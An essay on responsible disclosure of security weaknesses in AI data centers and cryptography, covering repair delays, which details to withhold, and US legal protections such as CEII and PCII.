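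In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitraş (2012) used data from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. These secret attacks lasted 312 days on average, so the lack of disclosure had not protected the victims. After disclosure, the volume of attacks using the flaws grew by up to 100,000 times, and a great many others joined the few skilled attackers who had already known about each flaw. The sample included only flaws that attackers were already exploiting, so the increase may not be typical.

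*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* reports that full disclosure, which means releasing the details to everyone at once, left the total volume of attacks unchanged, but the attacks came earlier and reached more of the possible targets. This result differs from Bilge and Dumitraş's but is compatible with it, because they compared the same flaws before and after the public knew of them, while the second study isolates the effect of full disclosure.

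Earlier attacks are worse even if their number stays the same, because they arrive before the repair. In the worked example, publication adds 0.05 attempts over ten years. If all of these added attempts came before a one-year repair was finished, the expected number of successful attacks would be 0.066 instead of 0.039. The break-even repair time would fall from 5.6 years to 3.3.

The same study found that full disclosure had a greater effect in periods when people reported many flaws, perhaps because attackers took advantage of overstretched security staff. By that measure, 2026 is a dangerous year. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports more than 100,000 by mid-November, and the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so publishing a flaw usually seems to lead to no known attack.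 But because the total has doubled, a steady share means that the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled too, to about 1,400.

Repairs have not kept up with discoveries. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its AI has found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a critical review by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix. Many of the reports may have been recent, so this figure does not measure how quickly flaws are repaired. Still, the backlog suggests that private warnings lose some of their advantage when they arrive faster than people can deal with them. Data center operators could face the same problem if AI tools produced long lists of possible weaknesses at their sites.

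### Why a building takes longer

Unlike a software patch, a physical repair has to start from the beginning at every site. The owner may have to redesign part of a building, order equipment, wait for it, install it and test it.

Waiting for equipment alone can delay a repair by years. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie reported in 2024 that large transformers took 80 to 210 weeks to arrive, or about one and a half to four years. Harris and Harris also found long back-orders. In the worked example, if a repair took four years, publication would still be better than silence if the added attempts were spread evenly over the decade, but slightly worse if they all came before the repair.

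Institutions can delay repairs more than suppliers do. In the substation case, the deadline for full compliance came about nine years after the National Academies finished their report.

Retrofits are also expensive because they can require shutting down the machines. Epoch AI's cost estimate implies that 100 megawatts of computing includes about $2.5 billion of servers and networking equipment. If the owner writes this off over five years, each week of shutdown wastes nearly $10 million, not counting lost customers. An owner who bears only part of the cost of an attack has little reason to accept that loss. Owners can reduce it by doing some work one hall at a time and leaving some until they have to stop the machines anyway to replace the chips. A repair could therefore be much cheaper if the warning arrives just before such an upgrade rather than just after.

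Even some computing equipment is hard to repair. In a December 2026 warning about cryptography, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) singled out the signature that shows whether a device's basic software is genuine and the hardware this check relies on. Owners may find these built-in features difficult or impossible to update after purchase, and may have to replace the device. Repair time therefore depends more on whether an owner can fix a weakness without buying anything than on whether the weakness is "digital" or "physical".

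While owners wait for a full repair, they can reduce their exposure by adding guards, restricting access or arranging backup capacity elsewhere. Suppose these measures lower an attack's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.5 after three months, while the full repair takes four years. The worked example would then give 0.049 expected successful attacks after publication instead of 0.066. This is a strong argument for warning owners before the public, even when the full repair will take longer than any reasonable deadline, because three months' notice can spare owners the period in which publication would do the most harm.

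### Telling the government first

A current dispute over cryptography shows how such a sequence can work. In the summer of 2026, AI companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) began privately telling the US government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The companies had not broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the results.

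The secret held for months. On December 2 the NSA publicly advised operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, and mentioned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use. The warning came sooner than the companies had expected, according to VandeHei. Many operators already had a reason to act. The agency's existing standard set a January 1 deadline, according to Otto (2026) in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

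Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses and consulted the government on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses were mathematical, did not affect the government's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery, but said they would move their own systems to the new cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

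The public warning named a class of system and a remedy but did not describe a method of attack. In Swire's terms, private warnings alone could not handle this case of information sharing. Nearly every organization uses cryptography, so nobody could have told all the defenders without telling attackers too. The general warning was useful because a remedy already existed, so organizations could start replacing the old cryptography without knowing what was wrong with it.

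The warning still carried an idea hazard, because any government with a strong AI program now knows that such weaknesses exist and that AI can find them. However, finding and using them would apparently take a great deal of computing power, which rules out most adversaries. The repair also can't protect messages sent before it, and the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. Each month of silence let them collect more, but it may also have kept a rival from starting its own search.

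Anthropic had treated other discoveries more openly. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes improved attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a deliberately weakened version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use, so there was nothing to repair and little for an attacker to exploit. The worked example would recommend treating the two cases differently, because the finder can publish freely when no one is exposed but should give defenders a head start when many people are.

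Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure but not a slowdown in research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She calls responsible disclosure essential when a discovery could threaten systems in use, particularly if defenders need time to assess it and respond. But she argues that cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of open research and attempted attacks, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, but her distinction between delaying publication and delaying discovery is sound. Defenders can use a delay in publication to make repairs, but they can't repair a weakness they don't know about. Delaying discovery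 protects them only if their rivals are slower to find the same weakness or would otherwise have stolen the discovery.

Someone can likewise think a report on data centers is too dangerous to publish without concluding that nobody should have done the research. The rest of the procedure would be harder to copy, because data centers have no agreed standard or lead agency, whereas cryptography had a tested replacement and an agency with the expertise to promote it. The government may also have mixed motives. The NSA collects foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, so it can gain from a weakness it is responsible for fixing. A government that learned how to disable data centers might similarly want to keep the method for use against a rival, and someone who had reported the weakness only to that government couldn't tell whether it had warned the owners.

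## Which details are sensitive: location, cooling and power, suppliers and staff

Anyone who reports a weakness to a government, to owners or to the public has to decide how much detail that audience needs. Harris and Harris published some details of the cheap attack in *America's Superintelligence Project*, withheld others and later explained part of their reasoning, so their report is a good case for working out which details are sensitive.

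### What Harris and Harris published and withheld

In November 2024, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris toured a data center with former special forces operators and intelligence professionals. The brothers report that one operator estimated the cost of destroying a key component at under $20,000. When they asked how long the repair would take, the site's head of security answered, "A year? Six months at least." Their published figures for cost and downtime seem to rest mainly on these two estimates.

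The figures give an adversary a reason to look for the method, but they are more useful to policymakers. Harris and Harris add that simple, cheap additions could block the lowest-cost versions of the attack, and that the attack was missing from every widely cited assessment they knew of. A legislator who reads this knows enough to order a review. The paper's main recommendation is to have people with experience of such operations test new data centers at the design stage. This also doesn't require naming the component, because competent testers would find the weakness themselves.

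In *Securing Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Edouard Harris said sources had asked for the redactions because the weaknesses were still there and were "universal, basically, across data centers today". He thought a smart person with a bit of time and money could exploit them. Such a person has no intelligence service to supply the missing details, so the redactions probably protect best against weaker adversaries. Capable states may not need the details. The brothers told Perrigo that an earlier attack on a component at a similar data center would have shut the site down for months if it had succeeded.

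Because of the redaction, owners learn that a cheap protection exists but not what to buy. Harris and Harris offer to share more on request, which helps owners who ask, provided Harris and Harris can tell real owners from impostors.

Leaving out details also makes claims easier to dismiss. Harris and Harris describe two security flaws at OpenAI without explaining them. A spokesperson told Perrigo that it was "not entirely clear what these claims refer to", but that they appeared outdated. Readers can't tell who is right. Edouard Harris published partly so that specialists could point out mistakes, but they can only do that if the claims are specific enough to check.

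Some of the missing passages contain remedies. Jeremie Harris said in the interview that they had removed certain solutions "for obvious reasons". A remedy can reveal the weakness it addresses, but remedies are also what policymakers most need, so it is important that they get the fuller version. The brothers' account is the only public evidence that it reached the White House, which did not answer Perrigo's request for comment.

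Redaction gaps show readers which topics involve sensitive details, even if the lengths of the gaps are randomized. Rewriting the passage in general terms avoids this.

Harris and Harris are more open about supply chains. They name one class of component and its main maker, and explain why both worry them. They want the government to support a secure alternative, which requires naming the component. The maker's name matters less to their argument, because a legislator would learn nearly as much from reading that one company dominates the market. Capable states surely know the name already. A weaker adversary might not, and would learn from Harris and Harris which component to study and which company to target.

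### Five tests

These choices suggest five questions to ask about any detail:

1. Does the point survive without it?
2. What does it add to what an adversary already knows or could cheaply find out?
3. How specific is it?
4. How long would a repair take?
5. Who gains from publication, and who loses?

It makes sense to ask first whether the argument needs the detail, because a writer can answer that without knowing anything about adversaries. If the argument doesn't need it, the writer can leave it out and skip the other questions. Harris and Harris lost little by omitting the attack method, since their case for testing new designs didn't depend on it. An argument for a replacement component, however, has to identify the component.

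A detail's specificity is easy to confuse with its marginal value to an attacker. A street address is very specific but adds almost nothing for an attacker who has a map. A cheap method of attack that works at most data centers could add a great deal, even though it names no site.

A detail stays dangerous until owners fix the weakness it reveals. A short delay in publishing may be enough if the repair takes a month, but if it takes years, the writer has to consider whether publishing the detail will speed up the repair at all.

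Asking who gains from secrecy helps expose requests for it that have little to do with attackers. It also helps identify people whom publication might harm even without an attack, such as employees who come under suspicion.

Applied to the four subjects, the tests give fairly clear results at the extremes.

| Subject | Usually publishable | Usually sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Location | A site's address, owner and size | Its internal layout and guard arrangements |
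| Cooling and power | The general dependence on both, and a site's total use of water and electricity | A gap in one site's backup systems, or its control settings |
| Suppliers | Dependence on one country for a class of equipment | The timing of a particular shipment, or a part that nobody tests |
| Staff | The operator's vetting policy | Individual employees' names, routines and personal pressures |

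### Location and layout

Iran found Stargate UAE although an online map showed only desert, and people with far fewer resources can find sites too. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that companies can use shell companies to hide their identities in public filings, but that a Texas realtor, Mason McCallister, still traced a suspected data center project near his home before anything had been built. He searched property records, asked the neighbors and found a power plant permit from a company that shared an address with a developer. Several local officials had told him they knew nothing about the project, so secrecy about the location had kept them uninformed without preventing him from tracing it.

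The inside of a building is much easier to hide. Satellites can't see it, and the attackers in RAND's study of federal maps would have needed current information about it. Few public arguments depend on the layout, since a resident can object to noise, traffic or water use without a floor plan. Firefighters do need one, but the owner can give it to them directly. Moving equipment inside a finished building is slow and expensive, so a published layout could help an attacker for years.

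Permit applications may contain both sensitive and non-sensitive information. A county can publish the address, the number of buildings and the amount of backup power, and share detailed interior drawings only with inspectors and emergency services. If it withholds the whole file because of a few drawings, it keeps residents from learning things an attacker could easily find elsewhere.

It is harder to decide whether the names of a data center's tenants are sensitive. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) discusses colocation, in which several companies rent space in one data center. Colocation accounts for more than 90% of public data centers and about a fifth of global computing capacity. Landlords rarely advertise their tenants' names, but Shah and Feldman want companies that handle advanced AI to know who their neighbors are.

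An adversary could use a published list of tenants to learn which building to enter to get near a particular AI company. Giving the list only to tenants would be safer, but one of them might be the spy. A landlord could instead tell each customer whether any tenant falls into a category the customer is worried about, such as companies subject to a certain government's intelligence laws. The customer could then decide whether to rent there without learning every neighbor's name.

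### Cooling and power

It is public knowledge that data centers depend on cooling and power. A site's total consumption indicates its rough size, which satellite images also show. People who want to hide these totals usually have commercial reasons, as in the Botetourt County dispute. NAIOP, a commercial real estate association, says that keeping them confidential can be crucial to a company's competitive standing.

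Sometimes secrecy results from a law with a different purpose. *Texas law shields San Antonio-area data center water usage from public records* (KSAT, 2026) reports that the public can't find out how much water the area's data centers use because of a state law that, according to its author, was meant to protect households. In August 2026, according to News From The States, Governor Greg Abbott wrote that Texas should deny data center proposals that don't disclose their power use, water use and tax breaks. Evidently the state government was also having trouble getting these figures.

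AI Now Institute's *Public Disclosure Laws* proposes that Congress ban secrecy for information that governments collect during data center applications. Its examples include energy and water use, noise studies and the value of tax breaks, all of which easily pass the tests. But the general wording is too broad, because read literally it would also cover a detailed drawing of the backup power system if a developer had to submit one. A law that listed the totals to be disclosed would serve residents just as well.

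Agencies could also give a reason for each redaction. Without one, readers can't tell whether a blacked-out figure would expose a weakness, a trade secret or just an unpopular number. A judge could also test the stated reason if someone sued for the unredacted documents. An environmental law center in Wisconsin sued the state's utility regulator for such documents in December 2025, according to The Daily Reporter (2025).

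A weakness at a particular site is the most specific kind of detail, so it is clearly sensitive. Control settings are sensitive too, although an operator can often change them quickly, like the key in Kerckhoffs's principle. Few, if any, public arguments seem to need them.

A flaw in a product that many sites use is more specific than a general weakness but isn't limited to one site. Amir Zaltzman, a researcher at the security company Claroty, found flaws in two types of equipment that are common in data centers. His talk abstract, published by the training organization SANS, describes the types of equipment and the possible consequences but leaves out the makers and models. This makes the abstract harder for an attacker to act on, though omitting the names hides less in a market with few large makers.

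The abstract doesn't cover whether the makers were told before publication or whether fixes exist. Zaltzman may well have told them, but an owner who reads the abstract won't know whether there is an update to install. One sentence on this would have helped owners act and given attackers very little, since a careful attacker would check for updates anyway.

### Suppliers

A government whose factories make most of a certain component already knows that foreign data centers depend on it. That government learns nothing when the dependence is published, but legislators need the information to decide whether to subsidize factories elsewhere or restrict imports. Harris and Harris expect moving these supply chains to take years. Such a long delay would normally be a reason for caution about publishing, but here the main adversary already has the information.

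Some remedies can't be kept secret. According to Shah and Feldman, the US Commerce Department drafted a restriction on selling Chinese equipment for use in American data centers, which the Trump administration shelved in early 2026. Such a rule has to identify the equipment it covers so that companies can obey it, but it doesn't have to explain how someone could tamper with that equipment.

Details of a particular shipment are sensitive because someone who knows when a component will leave the factory, who will carry it and which site it is for could reach it on the way. Outsiders rarely need to know this before delivery.

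A statement that operators never test a certain part is also sensitive, even if it names no company or site. An adversary could learn from it where tampering would go unnoticed, perhaps at every data center that uses the part. But operators may be able to start testing within months, so the writer can warn them privately, wait for testing to begin, and then publish the finding in the past tense.

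Suppliers reveal some of this information because they want to publicize having a large data center as a customer. If a press release names both the site and the equipment it bought, an attacker can combine it with other public information about each. Operators can require suppliers to get approval before announcing a sale. Suppliers can still tell investors their total sales to data centers.

In their article, Shah and Feldman argue that shared buildings, short-term contractors and unvetted hardware make espionage easier, and they propose standards for access, staff screening and equipment. They make this case without mentioning a weak point at any named site. An adversary could still pick up the general idea of renting space beside a target, but experienced intelligence services would hardly need the hint. So the article probably does more to inform companies choosing where to rent than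 to help adversaries.

### Staff

An operator can publish how it screens applicants, who may enter which areas and how employees can report a threat. Candidates have to know most of this anyway, and customers may ask for it. The operator should keep its detection methods and any information about individuals private. An employee's name and working hours could help someone recruit the employee as an insider or kidnap them, and information about debts or sick relatives could help even more. Publishing these details can also harm the employee directly.

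Deciding what to write about groups of employees is harder. Harris and Harris argue that the Chinese government pressures researchers through their relatives and property in China. They quote a senior researcher at a leading American AI lab who said that well over half of such researchers are foreign-born, and that many are Chinese nationals. Former officials told them that China targets people by ethnicity, including some American citizens.

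The Chinese government already knows all of this, including whom it has pressured, so the information is safe to publish by the marginal value test. The harm from publishing would fall on Chinese and Chinese American employees, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. Jeremie Harris was plainly uneasy about this in the podcast interview. He praised Chinese researchers' contributions, called the Chinese people the greatest victims of this coercion, and mentioned the internment of Japanese Americans as the extreme such an argument could lead to, but he still thought someone had to report the problem.

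Their evidence describes how the pressure works but doesn't measure how often it succeeds. For example, one former official told them that Chinese students at a Berkeley dormitory panicked during a power cut because they had to check in regularly with the authorities in China. Even if this story is accurate, it doesn't show what share of researchers pass on secrets.

That share matters, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, and 300 of them have close family in a rival country. Three of those 300 are passing secrets under pressure, and so is one of the other 700 for money. The chance that a given researcher is an insider threat is then

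3 / 300 = 1%

in the first group and

1 / 700 ≈ 0.14%

in the second. Family ties make the risk seven times higher, yet someone who suspected everyone in the first group would be wrong 99 times out of 100. Dismissing the whole group would cost the lab 297 loyal researchers and leave one of the four insiders in place.

Suspicion can also make the problem worse. A security team most needs to hear from employees whose parents have been threatened, but they may stay silent if coming forward means losing their jobs. Birthplace can also be a poor guide to loyalty. Edouard Harris mentioned Klaus Fuchs, who stole secrets from the Manhattan Project despite its surveillance. Fuchs was born in Germany, the wartime enemy, but spied for the Soviet Union out of political conviction.

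A writer can make most of the argument for better vetting without singling out a nationality. They can describe what a government does to people within its reach and recommend checks for everyone with sensitive access, whatever pressure they might face. Leaving out the government's name would go too far, because security teams need to know which governments coerce relatives. But describing a government's conduct gives readers less reason to distrust a colleague than stating how many colleagues come from that country.

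### What US law protects

Two American legal categories already separate sensitive infrastructure information from the rest. After the September 11 attacks, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (2003) created one of them, now called Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII), and Congress later expanded it.

The core definition in the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII)* (2020) covers specific engineering, vulnerability or detailed design information about critical infrastructure. The information must give details about producing or moving energy, be useful to someone planning an attack, already be exempt from federal public records requests, and do more than give a general location.

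CEII is much narrower than Rumsfeld's test because information must meet other conditions besides being useful to an attacker. Those conditions resemble the tests for specificity and location above. Under the rule, someone who needs protected material can explain why and sign a nondisclosure agreement, and an official then weighs the need against the sensitivity. Landowners near a project can get detailed route maps without signing anything.

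Data centers fit this category poorly because they consume energy rather than supply it. Documents about a site's own power plant or its link to the high-voltage grid might qualify if they reach a federal agency, but documents about its cooling system, server halls or staff would not. The Energy Department's version of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), also excludes facilities that distribute electricity locally.

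In May 2025 President Trump ordered that support structures for AI data centers on Energy Department land count as "defense critical electric infrastructure", according to ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025). This could make it easier to protect documents about those data centers' power supply, but most AI data centers are on private land.

Protected Critical Infrastructure Information, or PCII, is a better fit. eCFR's *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information* (2006), part of the government's online edition of its regulations, sets out the rules. PCII covers security information that is not customarily public, including vulnerability assessments, past problems and repairs. It applies to systems and assets so vital that losing them would debilitate security, the economy or public health. The definition does not require the asset to belong to one of the 16 recognized sectors.

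A very large AI data center could therefore plausibly qualify already, though a small one might not. Nick Andersen of CISA, which runs the PCII program, has called the data centers behind AI "probably critical" but treated AI itself as something that depends on infrastructure, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*.

The Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) program protects only information that someone voluntarily sends to CISA, labels correctly and certifies as not customarily public. Private individuals can submit information, so both owners and independent researchers could use the program. CISA can use the information to issue a general warning that hides its source. Other agencies need consent from both the submitter and the program's manager to use it for unrelated regulation. This restriction encourages companies to be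 candid, but it may also prevent an agency that learns of a weakness this way from using the information to force a repair.

Both categories restrict officials and people who receive protected documents. They don't stop a journalist or think tank from publishing what it discovers independently. For people outside those two groups, the categories are mainly useful as examples of how to decide which details are sensitive.

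Making data centers a recognized sector would not change this, and it may not be necessary for confidential reporting, but it would bring other benefits. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, reports that designated industries get threat intelligence and help with incidents, often for free. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expects a bureaucratic fight over which agency would lead. The United Kingdom already treats data centers as a separate sector, and several witnesses at a House hearing in April 2026 favored doing the same in the United States, according to CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers*.

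Critics worry about what else designation would allow. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, writes that industry groups have spent months trying to expand the exchange of information about US citizens between AI companies and federal law enforcement. Companies can report faulty components without sharing information about protesters, so Congress could protect those reports without authorizing surveillance. A law that did both would give residents a reason to oppose even the useful part.

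### Review, separate versions and delay

Operators can often tell a writer whether a weakness still exists and whether a harmless-looking detail would give an attacker the last information they need. But operators also have an interest in removing anything embarrassing. The CEII procedure offers a reasonable compromise. Before the commission releases information that someone submitted as CEII, it gives the submitter at least five business days to comment. It can overrule the submitter's objections, but it must respond to them. A think tank could treat operators the same way, with a longer comment period for a technical report.

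If a weakness affects the whole industry, one operator's opinion is not enough, and a trade channel can reach more operators. Scott Algeier, who runs an information-sharing center for technology companies, told the House hearing that the center had set up a special interest group for data center providers. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* describes similar centers in other sectors, along with coordinating bodies where companies and officials could talk confidentially.

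Those bodies have become less dependable. The Trump administration eliminated the framework for them in 2025, to the dismay of experts and operators, and the Department of Homeland Security proposed a replacement in July 2026 (Geller, 2026, *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*). Writers can't assume a suitable official channel will exist when they need one, so they should find out whom to contact before they discover something serious.

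Review by people who think like attackers also helps. Harris and Harris learned what to withhold partly from former operators, who saw possibilities that data center staff had missed. A writer who knows only the engineering may remove an alarming number that is useless to attackers and leave in a detail that would help them.

When a report needs both a public and a restricted version, the public one should make sense by itself. It can give the conclusion, the writer's confidence in it, the kind of evidence that supports it and what readers should do. The restricted version can contain the site, the method and the exact repair. The CEII rule similarly requires companies to separate the sensitive passages where they can and submit a redacted copy for the public.

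Restricted versions should go only to a few people who need the details for their work and have agreed to protect them. In the substation case, some people who saw the study had not signed such an agreement. It helps if at least one recipient is a competent reader who doesn't own the site or profit from selling protection. If a company dismisses a redacted claim as outdated, that person can publicly confirm that the evidence supports the conclusion.

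How long to withhold a detail depends on what it is. A shipping schedule stops being useful to an attacker when the equipment arrives, and a control setting stops being useful when the operator changes it. A floor plan may stay sensitive as long as the building stands. Under the CEII rule, a designation lasts up to five years unless officials renew it. Even after it lapses, the document stays secret until an official decides to release it, so information can remain secret just because nobody has reviewed it.

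A writer can avoid this by choosing a review date at the start and giving it to the owners as a deadline for the repair. If they have done nothing by then, the writer can publish that the weakness remains, without explaining how to exploit it. Attackers would learn that it is worth continuing to look, which is a real drawback, but the private warning's failure would also become known to customers, insurers and legislators, who can make the owners act.
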